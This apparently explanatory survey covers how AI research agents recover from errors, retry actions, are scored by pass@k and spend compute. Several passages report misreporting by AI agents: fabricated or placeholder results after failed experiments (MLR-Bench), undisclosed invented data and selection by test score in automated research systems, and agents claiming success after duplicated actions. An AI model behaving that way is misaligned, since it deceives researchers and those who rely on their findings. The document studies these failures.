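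Choosing a model by its test score tends to make that score overstate the model's accuracy, even if the training data are clean. Suppose the agent trains 20 classifiers that all have a true accuracy of 81%, and tests each on 1,000 photographs. Their scores will differ by chance, and if their errors are independent, the highest will average about 83.3%. An agent that reports the highest score will overstate that classifier's accuracy on new patients by an average of about 2.3 percentage points.

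An agent that chooses the best of 20 classifiers by their test scores can't undo the error by restoring files. Even if it deletes the scores and retrains the winner from scratch, it still knows which one won. It needs photographs that have played no part in any decision, and once it has used them all, it can no longer repair the error. Researchers could instead restart the agent using a state saved before it saw the scores, which they can't do with a person. But if they restart it whenever the score is poor and keep the best run, they repeat the error by choosing according to test score.

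Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether two automated research systems, AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, choose their results this way. They collected 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. Each system chose from both versions 200 times.

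| System | Chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, original test scores | Same, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 0% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory | 1% | 10% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they caused the shift. But real candidates rarely have such contradictory scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much this habit inflates the results in the systems' papers.

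The same study checked whether AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory trained on test data. The researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so a method that had not trained on them could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had done so. But AI Scientist v2 reported more than 97% accuracy in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had invented its own data or used only part of the data supplied, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

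### Silent errors in papers written by agents

An agent can turn a crash, which is easy to repair, into a silent error. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on experiments for ten machine learning research tasks. In eight, the agent reported results based on invented or placeholder data. The logs showed that it often did this after an experiment failed to run, generating plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure. It continued to do so when told not to fabricate results.

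The sample is small and the model is old. Language-model judges identified the eight cases, partly by reading the code and logs. Human reviewers worked mostly from the papers and noticed fewer of them, although one objected that random guessing should score about 0.5, not the reported 0.65.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a larger and more recent count in *FARS*. Their automated system wrote 166 AI papers in 417 hours for about $186,000. Volunteer researchers then wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. They had access to the code, logs and raw results, and were instructed to check each paper's claims against them. The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of these papers (28%).

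That figure also includes mathematical errors, internal contradictions and badly designed experiments, so it is not a rate of fabrication. Reviewers may also have missed many problems. The 39 papers received only 47 flags between them, so at least 31 were flagged by a single reviewer, and 45 of the 140 papers had only one reviewer. Reviewers reported problems in 44% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and 2% of those that gave the highest rating any paper received. This may be because weak papers contain more errors, but finding an error would also lead a reviewer to lower the rating.

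*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites two further counts. Beel and colleagues found that five of twelve automated experiments failed, and that four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In SciIntegrity-Bench, 34% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed work, but its designers had built the situations to test research integrity. These studies used different systems and counted different things, so an average of their rates would mean little. Both show that a finished paper is weak evidence of sound research.

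Logs and code can be more useful than the paper for finding such errors. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah asked a language model to audit projects for four faults, including leakage and selection by test score. Half of the projects had the fault in question. From the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, and its accuracy on leakage rose from 46% to 80%. The researchers had inserted the leaks by hand, so natural ones might be harder to find.

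Even with the logs, the auditor flagged 30% of sound projects. With the same error rates on a collection like the FARS papers, where 28% have faults, it would flag about 44% of the papers. Half of those would be sound, so someone would still have to investigate each flag.

Researchers can correct or withdraw a false result after publishing it, but they can't reach everyone who read it or undo the work that others built on it. If the hospital has already used the mole study to choose a classifier, a correction won't help the patients whose moles the classifier has misclassified. The last chance to repair an error completely is before publication. Tang and colleagues had people check a small selection of the FARS papers for accuracy, real citations and agreement with the recorded results before submitting them to a public archive.

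### How the set-up changes what an agent can undo

An action that is harmless in one project can be irreversible in another. Deleting the mole photographs wastes a few minutes if the agent was working on a copy, but it may end the study if the agent had the only one. Version control, which stores every committed version of a file, makes most mistakes in code easy to reverse, but it often doesn't cover large data sets and checkpoints, which need their own backups. Permissions can prevent the loss, for example by letting the agent read the original photographs but not change them.

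FARS combines several of these protections. It commits each task's output to version control as soon as the task ends, and after an interruption it resumes from the last unfinished task. Its agents can install extra software but can't alter the shared base that most experiments depend on. Agents can control only their own computing jobs. The system shuts those jobs down when the agents finish or stop early, so a forgotten job can't use up the budget.

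Test data need more than backups, because restoring a backup can't undo what the agent has learned from the data. The hospital could keep the test photographs on a separate computer that scores one final classifier and then accepts no more requests. A similar setup in AI Scientist v2 would have kept the test scores out of the step that chooses between candidates.

None of this helps with actions that affect things outside the project. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's own state doesn't undo a payment or a sent message, and the restored agent may repeat it.

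*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) lists the possibility of irreversible mistakes as one of 16 factors that make a task "messy", as real work often is. The factor applies if a worker at the 20th percentile of people with the right background would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowered the achievable score. Two related factors are difficulty returning to the starting state and dependence on a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses.

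METR's tasks had an average of 3.2 of the 16 factors, and none had more than eight. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Each additional factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. This figure covers all the factors together, so it doesn't show how much irreversible mistakes contribute. METR had no tasks as messy as writing a research paper, so the figure can't confidently be extended to that work, but it suggests that agents would do worse on real research than on METR's tasks of the same length.

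### When a retry repeats the damage

Retrying after an error message is safe only if the failed action had no effect. Suppose the agent asks a computing cluster to start a training job, and the job starts, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees only that its request timed out. If it sends the request again, two copies of the job will use up the budget, and they may overwrite each other's checkpoints.

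Sah and colleagues simulated lost confirmations like this in UndoBench. The 53% duplication rate reported earlier is an average over twelve workflows with very different protections. In five workflows, retrying duplicated the effect in all 400 trials. In others it never did, for example because a database blocked the repeated change. The harness also retried automatically, up to three times, so the result reflects that rule more than the judgement of the two small models. Larger models did no better under the same rule, with duplicates in 66% of trials for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2.

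Whether automatic retries worked depended heavily on when the fault struck. Among tasks that the two larger models could otherwise do, retries led to success in 78% of trials, without causing duplicates, when the fault struck before the request took effect. They led to success in 21% when the request had taken effect and only the confirmation was lost, and in none of the trials of four workflows where the fault interrupted a change halfway through. An agent that sees only a timeout can't tell which of these has happened, so a harmless retry may just have been lucky. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore counts an unjustified retry as an error even if it duplicates nothing.

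An agent can avoid duplicating an action by checking whether it took effect before retrying. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with LIMBO, a set of simulated services for tasks such as billing customers, sending email and releasing software. The study covers 25,930 runs, mostly by nine recent models instructed to do everything exactly once. When an action succeeded and only its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first.

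Checking failed when the original request was still in transit. The agents found no sign of it and sent it again, and then both requests took effect. This happened in 56% of the strongest models' runs. The figure was 74% when the network delivered a single request twice, which produces no error message. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task, so the error went unreported.

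Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve this problem unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. If the first request was lost, the agent can finish the task only by sending another. Up to that point, a late request looks exactly the same to the agent as a lost one, so it will send another in that case too. Waiting helps only if the agent waits longer than the delay. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking led to exactly one execution in 84% of runs, at an average of 50 simulated minutes per run.

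The strongest models duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to check, compared with about 30% of those they could check but that had no other protection against duplication. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

A more reliable solution is to attach a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request. The service carries out a request with a given key only once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li allowed keys on every action that needed one and changed nothing else, the duplication rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 retries of late requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In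 UndoBench, when every service supported keys, duplicates disappeared and the two larger models recovered in 97% of the trials they could otherwise complete.

The harness should store the key rather than compute it from each request. Wang and colleagues note that a language model writes every request anew, so a retry may be worded slightly differently and produce a different key. For a training job, the key could be a fixed experiment number, and the cluster would reject a second job with the same number.

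## What repeated sampling shows: pass@1 and pass@k

When an agent can't find or undo its error, somebody can discard the run and start the task again. To study how much this helps, researchers use repeated sampling, in which they give the same agent the same task several times, each time from a clean start. The runs differ because a language model's output is partly random.

Pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The gap between them is the share of tasks on which the first attempt fails but a later one succeeds. If an agent has a pass@1 of 60% and a pass@5 of 80%, four fresh attempts would turn half of its first-attempt failures into successes, provided that the successful attempt can be identified.

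### Estimating pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made 200 attempts at each task and used all of them. If n attempts at a task include s successes, their estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

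Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt fails. With ten attempts and three successes, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 53%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

Putting the observed success rate, s/n, into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − s/n)^k, gives 51% instead. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

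The estimator assumes that the attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large compared with k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that count the test cases for a single program as separate attempts. Companies can also mix up pass@1 and pass@k. Dastidar's company reported a score of 77.6% for its agent on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, by combining single attempts with the best of several. After regrading, Dastidar put pass@1 at 75.2% and the best-of-several score at 83.0%.

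### How success is spread over tasks

Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. For example, one agent might have a 50% chance of success at every task, while another always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | All four attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance at every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always succeeds at half, never at the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

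Restarting helps the first agent a great deal but doesn't help the second. The last column, often written pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters to someone who will run the agent many times and can't check each result. The estimate for one task is C(s, k) / C(n, k). Pass^k is always less than or equal to pass@1, which is always less than or equal to pass@k. *Beyond pass@1* gives GPT-4o a pass@1 of 61% and a "pass@8" of 25% on retail tasks, but the 25% is actually pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed.

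One recent agent's results are close to the second row of the table. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Astra, set to low effort, attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It succeeded on all five attempts at 42 tasks, on four attempts at two tasks, and on none at the other six. Its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was only 88.0%. Of its 32 failed runs, 30 came from the six tasks it never completed.

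Because of this spread, the agent with the better pass@1 can have the worse pass@k. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three tasks. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and another with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%. Pass@1 is 53% for the first model and 13% for the second. Pass@100 is about 70% for the first and almost 100% for the second, because the first rarely solves its hardest task even in 100 attempts.

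### Restarting the run or retrying one step

Repeated sampling restarts the whole task, while the retry formula from the mathematics section applies to repeating only the failed step. In the ten-step example, each step succeeds 90% of the time, so one complete run succeeds 35% of the time. The table compares four complete runs and a check of each final result with up to four tries per step and a check after every step.

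| | Work done | Success with perfect checks | Success if each check misses one error in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four whole runs | 40 steps | 82% | 67% |
| Up to four tries per step | About 11 steps | 99.9% | 80% |

Retrying single steps takes less work because the agent doesn't have to throw away nine good steps for one bad one. Even if it retries whole runs one at a time and stops at the first success, it does about 24 steps on average, twice as many as when it retries single steps.

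But the 99.9% depends on a perfect check at each of the ten steps, while restarting needs only a perfect check of the final result. If the final check is reliable but the step checks miss one error in five, restarting succeeds 82% of the time and retrying steps 80%. In many real tasks, the final result is easier to check than the individual steps. For example, it is easier to run a test suite on a finished program than to judge the decision about which file to open first.

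*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) applies the step-by-step method to coding agents. A small language model scores each action before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives, and the small model chooses among them by predicting their effects on the code. The system can therefore reject a bad action before it does any damage, but if a wrong action scores high, the agent carries it out without further checks.

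### Early results

Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% within 100 attempts. The problems varied widely in difficulty. On three that the paper shows, the chance of success per attempt was 90%, 17% and 0.5%. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

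Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, repeated whole runs of an agent on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real bugs and other issues from Python projects. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one run each and 56% within 250 runs each. The best single-run system at the time solved 43%. On 11.3% of the issues, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same code, so some successes may have been luck, but the results were similar without those issues.

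*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed these runs and found that the share of issues still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly in proportion to k^−0.12. Doubling the number of attempts therefore removes only about 8% of the remaining failures, and halving those failures takes about 320 times as many attempts.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) reports that, on 75 Kaggle competitions, o1-preview won a medal 16.9% of the time with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o went from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six. Both used AIDE, the agent that repairs crashes as part of its search. If o1-preview had the same 16.9% chance on every attempt at every competition, it would have reached 77% in eight attempts. Seven fresh attempts turned about a fifth of its failures into medals, so chance decided some of those failures, but most remain unexplained.

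### Recent coding and research agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software issues. The table shows the results for two of the agents, alongside the results we would expect if an agent's chance of success were the same on every issue.

| Agent's language model | pass@1 | pass@5 | Predicted pass@5 | All five succeed | Predicted |
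|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |

Over five runs per issue, DeepSWE would therefore succeed every time on about 15% of the issues, never on 47%, and sometimes on the remaining 37%, which are the only issues where restarting can help.

Small differences early in a run can decide these cases. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the language model Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one, the model then searched a single file without checking that it was the right one, and eventually put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. A check on each step would probably have accepted both searches, so starting the task over could fix a failure that retrying individual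 steps would miss.

On MLE-bench, the gap between pass@1 and pass@k has almost disappeared for some systems. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes an agent that won medals in 70.2% of its runs. With three attempts at each of the 75 competitions, it won at least one medal in 54 of them (72.0%). By these figures, 63 of its 67 failed runs came from the 21 competitions in which it never won a medal.

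ScienceFlow's agent saves its complete workspace whenever it gets a new result. From time to time, it decides whether to continue from its current state or return to an earlier one, and whether to change direction. This lets it make several attempts within one run, which would raise pass@1 and leave less to gain from restarting. This is a plausible reason for the small gap, but the comparison with o1-preview can't confirm it, because the models are different and ScienceFlow had three attempts while o1-preview had eight.

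AI can win medals in some of the 21 competitions. The system in *Pro² Agent* (2026) won medals in 57 competitions, at least three of which must be among the 21. It had 48 hours for each competition, twice ScienceFlow's limit.

Medals are also a crude measure of success. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1, so a score of 0.99996 earns no medal. Tiny differences between runs can produce a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k when scores are near such a threshold, while even large improvements produce no gap if scores stay far below it. In the paper's experiments, nine tasks never produced a medal, and one task accounted for 17 of the 31 golds.

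*Unsatz* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether a fresh run can succeed where an earlier one failed. It tests agents on scientific discovery in 80 artificial worlds, without telling them what form the answer should take. Two of the cheaper agents, running DeepSeek and Gemini models, tried each world three times. Their further runs succeeded 70% of the time when the first run had succeeded, but only 6% of the time (16 of 250) when it had failed. The results of the two leading agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, varied more between runs on a smaller set of worlds, so restarting might help them more.

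Success on difficult tasks can still depend heavily on chance. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers planning and optimisation problems, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 13.7% of the hard tasks per run and 32.4% in at least one of three runs. If it had the same chance of solving every hard task, the second figure would be about 36%, so its successes were spread almost evenly across the tasks. It solved 56% of the easy tasks in at least one of three runs, when an equal chance at every task would give 78%. With only 34 hard tasks and 32 easy ones, the difference between the two groups may be partly luck.

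*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reran Claude Opus 4.6 on six scientific benchmarks. Improvements from ordinary engineering were similar in every run, while those that depended on a new insight varied more. Extra attempts may therefore be most useful when an agent needs an idea it doesn't reliably come up with.

### Restarting is different from recovering

A high pass@k does not show that an agent can repair its errors. The agent may succeed on a second run because it never makes the error that ruined the first. For example, it might happen to split the mole photographs by patient the second time, without having noticed anything wrong with the first split.

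Better recovery can even reduce the gap between pass@1 and pass@k. In the ten-step example, an agent that repairs none of its errors has a pass@1 of 35% and a pass@4 of 82%, a gap of 47 percentage points. If it repairs 60% of them, pass@1 rises to 66% and pass@4 to 99%, a gap of 32 points. If it repairs 90%, the gap is under 10 points. An agent that fails the same tasks every time also has a small gap, so a small gap alone doesn't show that an agent recovers well. The low pass@3 scores in CUA-Recovery are more informative, because each attempt there starts with an error already in place.

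The amount of randomness in the model's choices also affects the gap. Chen and colleagues found that one Codex model needed much more randomness for its best pass@100 than for its best pass@1. More varied attempts are more likely to include at least one success, but a typical attempt can be worse.

Repeated attempts by one agent may all fail for the same reason. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) therefore defines a version of pass@k in which each attempt comes from a different agent. Suppose one agent always solves only the first half of a set of tasks, and another always solves only the second half. Running either agent twice solves 50% of the tasks, while running each once solves all of them. If switching agents helps much more than rerunning the same one, the failures reflect that agent's weaknesses rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

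### Choosing the successful attempt

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle with access to the tests picks the best attempt. In practice, a selector such as a test suite, a vote or a judge model has to choose.

Voting works poorly when correct answers are rare. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B mathematics problems and increased the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting or a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because the extra correct answers were too few to win a vote and the scoring model couldn't pick them out.

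Selectors for software do better. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran the small model GPT-5.4 nano eight times on each of the 500 issues that Bjarnason and colleagues used. A single run solved 67.0% of the issues, and at least one of the eight runs solved 79.0%. Their selector, which filtered the attempts and then compared them in pairs, picked a correct one for 76.4% of the issues, achieving 78% of the possible gain over a single run.

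Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that repeated voting can make a weak selector more accurate. If a judge picks the better of two attempts 60% of the time, a majority of 25 independent votes will be right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The proof requires the votes to be independent, but a judge that misunderstands the task may make the same mistake every time. Better information can help more than extra votes. When the selector for another model, Qwen3.6-27B, was given more of the surrounding code, it captured 40% of the possible gain instead of 24%.

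In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), each of eight runs writes a proposed fix and tests, and the system chooses a fix by trying the candidates against the tests from all the runs. It solved 376 of 500 issues, compared with an average of 339 for a single run and 408 with a perfect selector. The paper describes this as 92% of the perfect selector's total, but a single run already reaches 83%. The system captured about 54% of the possible gain over a single run.

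Extra attempts also give the selector more chances to accept a wrong answer. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. The agent submits the first attempt that passes a check, and the check accepts 10% of wrong attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct answer submitted | Tasks with a wrong answer submitted |
|---|---|---|
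| 1 | 46% | 5% |
| 10 | 56% | 30% |

Again, most of the later attempts are on hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns of the same effect when researchers collect accepted answers to train new models.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* measured the harm from wrong programs that pass the tests, using the programming problems from the Codex study. It selected programs with the problems' original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find the errors those had missed. For example, one function was supposed to keep only the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests never checked. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even with no penalty for extra attempts. Some weaker models could not match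 a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made.

A selector can do still more harm if it prefers a particular error. Suppose the agent runs the mole study five times, has a one-in-five chance of splitting the photographs wrongly in each run, and reports the run with the highest accuracy. At least one run is almost certain to be sound, so pass@5 is close to 100%. But there is a 67% chance that at least one run has a bad split, in which case the agent will report a bad run because the split inflates its accuracy. The hospital would receive a sound result only 33% of the time, compared with 80% if the agent ran the study once.

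## The compute and time that retries cost

An agent can identify the right repair for an error and still lack the time or compute to make it. The agent in the first section, for example, noticed its bad data split too late to finish within eight hours. Whether an agent can try again depends largely on how early the failure shows.

### Early and late discovery

Suppose training the mole classifier takes 10 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the agent retries until one succeeds. It needs an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, attempts. If the agent can detect failure only at the end of an attempt, every attempt uses the full 10 GPU-hours, so the average total is about 16.7 GPU-hours.

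If failure shows after one hour, the agent can stop there. It still makes an average of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, failed attempts, but each costs 1 GPU-hour instead of 10, and the average total falls to 10.7. In symbols,

expected cost = T + d(1 − p)/p

where T is the cost of a successful attempt, d is the cost of a failed one, and p is the chance of success. Early discovery saves more when failures are common. With p = 0.2, the average cost is 50 GPU-hours if failures show at the end and 14 if they show after an hour.

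A fixed compute budget limits the number of attempts. With 30 GPU-hours, the agent can make three full attempts of 10 GPU-hours each. If each attempt fails 40% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. If the agent can detect a failure after one GPU-hour, it needs only 12 GPU-hours for the same chance of success, enough for two failed attempts and a complete one.

| Budget | Chance of success if failure shows at the end | Chance of success if failure shows after one hour |
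|---|---|---|
| 10 GPU-hours | 60% | 60% |
| 12 GPU-hours | 60% | 94% |
| 15 GPU-hours | 60% | 99.6% |
| 20 GPU-hours | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 30 GPU-hours | 94% | over 99.9% |

Extra money helps only if further attempts have a real chance of success.

### Small trial runs and early checks

A small trial run can reveal some failures, such as broken code, before full-scale training begins. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* describes a LinkedIn system that first trains each new model for 30 steps on a single GPU. The system checks that the loss falls, that the outputs remain numerically stable, and that the loss doesn't start suspiciously low. Agents completed full-scale training in 92 of 115 projects, but 15 of those 92 models missed their quality targets, a kind of failure that 30 steps of training can't reveal.

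An imperfect check can still save a lot of compute. Suppose the one-hour check misses one failure in five, which then shows only at the end of the run, and wrongly stops one good run in ten. Each success then takes an average of 12.2 GPU-hours, still well below the 16.7 needed without the check. A false alarm wastes only an hour if the agent tries the same experiment again, but it does more harm if the agent gives up on a good idea.

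In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents sometimes raised such false alarms, stopping training because of weak or invented evidence. In four cases, the agent believed that a script had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. Agents repeatedly made such errors by confusing total processor time with elapsed time. A program that keeps 20 processor cores busy for ten minutes uses 200 minutes of processor time.

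Agents may also ignore an early result that settles the question. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, a team should adopt. An optimizer had to train fast enough and reach a lower loss than the current one. It was clear within half an hour that eight of the nine could not meet these requirements. The agent still trained every candidate to the end, in fifty runs that took 19 hours on four GPUs instead of 4 hours. Its answer was correct, so a benchmark that scored only the answer would not have measured the waste. The GPU time cost about $520, and the agent's tokens about $2.

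Pakhomov and colleagues then built a harness that makes the agent name, before any job starts, the result that could rule out each candidate with the least compute. An ordinary program runs the jobs that produce these results early, has an agent judge the results, and cancels the remaining jobs of any candidate that fails. In a comparison of ways to compress a language model's working memory, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 9.7 hours without the harness and 4.5 with it. Six candidates failed in the first half hour, which removed 21 of the 36 planned evaluations, including one that would have taken 8.1 hours.

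The harness can stop an experiment early only if the agent's plan includes tests for whether there is enough data. In another task, the agent had to find which of three optimizers had the lowest average loss, using up to 49 training runs. A careful schedule that tested the results at set points stopped after 24 runs, but 21 of 48 agent plans included no such tests. Attempts that used all 49 training runs took about twice as long as the careful schedule. The agent has to plan the tests in advance because stopping as soon as a result looks good makes a false finding more likely.

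### Running attempts in parallel

Running several attempts at once can save time but usually uses more compute. The table compares four ways of making up to three attempts at the ten-hour experiment, with one GPU per attempt. Each has a 93.6% chance of success.

| | Average compute | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, failure shows at the end | 15.6 GPU-hours | 15.6 hours | 30 hours |
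| Three at once, failure shows at the end | 30 GPU-hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| One at a time, failure shows after one hour | 10.0 GPU-hours | 10.0 hours | 12 hours |
| Three at once, failure shows after one hour | 11.4 GPU-hours | 9.4 hours | 10 hours |

In the last row, the agent keeps one attempt after the first hour and stops the others. Early checks therefore greatly reduce the compute that parallel attempts use. But if all three attempts contain the same bug, the agent spends compute on three failures and learns no more than it would from one.

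More GPUs can't speed up a chain of repairs in which each depends on the result of the last. Suppose a program has three bugs, and each crashes it an hour into the run, before it reaches the next bug. The agent must run the program, read the error message, fix the bug and run it again. Finding all three bugs takes three hours, however many GPUs the agent has. Checkpoints could shorten the wait only if the work done before each crash was still valid after the fix.

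Agents that work in rounds also have to wait for the slowest experiment. LinkedIn's agents typically run four experiments at once and start the next round only when all four have finished. This lets them compare every result with the same current best model, but the waiting counts against their time budget. If the four experiments take 2, 2, 3 and 8 hours, the round takes 8 hours, and four GPUs reserved for the whole round would be idle for 17 of their 32 GPU-hours.

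Retries can make rounds much longer. Suppose that a round runs four of the ten-hour experiments in parallel, that failures show up only at the end, and that the next round can't begin until all four have succeeded. The average round then lasts 27.7 hours, compared with 16.7 hours for a round with one experiment. In 87% of rounds, at least one of the four experiments needs a second attempt.

The order of the jobs also affects the waiting time. Pakhomov and colleagues included three tasks in which one evaluation took 8.1 hours, far longer than the rest. In 38 runs, agents started this evaluation a median of 3.4 hours into the run, so other GPUs were often idle while it finished. If such a job failed at the end, a retry would add eight hours.

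Waiting costs money if the agent has reserved the GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the same 16 training jobs in each of three attempts at another task. The fastest attempt held the four GPUs for 1.74 hours. The slowest held them for 3.68 hours, more than twice as long, and all four were idle for two of those hours.

### How often to save a long training run

A long training run can stop because a machine breaks down or, at LinkedIn, because a more urgent job needs the GPUs, even if nothing is wrong with the experiment. An agent that saves checkpoints too rarely loses a lot of work at each interruption, but saving too often takes up much of the run's time.

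Suppose that each save takes C hours, that the agent saves every τ (tau) hours, and that interruptions come an average of M hours apart. Saving takes up a share C/τ of the time. An interruption comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys τ/2 hours of work, which is a share τ/(2M) of the time. The sum of these shares is smallest when they are equal, which gives

τ = √(2CM)

This is the Young approximation, which John Young published in 1974. It works best when saving takes much less time than the average gap between interruptions.

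For example, suppose a training run uses 100 machines, and each breaks down once every 4,000 hours on average. Some machine will then interrupt the run about every 40 hours. If a save takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 0.05 × 40), or 2 hours. Saving and redoing lost work each take 2.5% of the time, for a total of 5%. Saving every 15 minutes would raise the total to about 20%, and saving every 10 hours would raise it to about 13%. But saving every hour or every four hours would raise it to only 6.3%, so a rough estimate of M is good enough.

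The formula applies to interruptions but not to design mistakes. If the agent has split the mole photographs wrongly, every checkpoint from that training run contains the error. Keeping the output of each stage, such as the cleaned photographs, lets the agent redo only the work that came after the mistake.

### Predicting a result before running the experiment

An agent would save more if it could recognise a failure without running the program. *MLE-World* trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict what a machine learning program will print, including any error message and its validation score. The training data were records of 497,056 programs that AIDE had written for 17 Kaggle tasks.

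At each step of the search, the agent writes several candidate programs and uses the model's predictions to pick one or combine them into one. The agent runs the resulting program if the prediction's confidence is low or the model predicts a new best score. Otherwise, it treats the prediction as the result and moves on. It never runs a program that the model predicts will exceed the time limit.

On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for a much larger DeepSeek model without this training. In trials with a 12-hour limit, ordinary AIDE spent an average of 9.9 hours running programs, while five versions that used the predictions to skip runs spent 4.8 to 6.2 hours. Their average scores would have placed them between the 48th and 55th percentiles of human competitors, compared with the 45th for ordinary AIDE. Each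 task had only three trials, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The model is worst at predicting the failures that take the most time. Its predictions matched the output of 76% of programs that crashed but only 46% of those that ran out of time. Crashes usually happen within seconds, while a program that runs out of time uses all the time it was allowed. A confident but wrong prediction can also make the agent abandon a good program without testing it.

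Training the predictor also took about 340 GPU-hours, not counting the half a million earlier runs. If each trial uses one similar GPU and saves about 4.4 hours, the predictor saves that much GPU time after about 80 trials. It may be less useful on unfamiliar work, since its accuracy fell to 53% on three tasks outside its training data.

### How much compute agents lose

The number of failed programs varies widely between systems. One of the lowest counts is in *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where 26 of 500 jobs failed. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had a total of 32 GPUs and 104 hours to improve a small language model. They started with working code, and separate software managed the jobs, which probably helped.

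| Source | What it counted | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| *MLE-World* | Programs from AIDE, with five Qwen models | 59% |
| Au and colleagues | Programs from ordinary AIDE, with GPT-5-mini | 45% |
| *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* | Projects that did not get through full-scale training | 20% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Jobs in one research campaign | 5% |

The share of programs that fail can be very different from the share of compute lost. In the *MLE-World* records, 52% of programs crashed, 7% ran out of time and 41% finished normally. If a crash took one minute, a normal run took 30 minutes and the time limit was one hour, crashes would use 3% of the compute and timeouts 25%. The 59% of programs that failed would therefore use only 28% of the compute.

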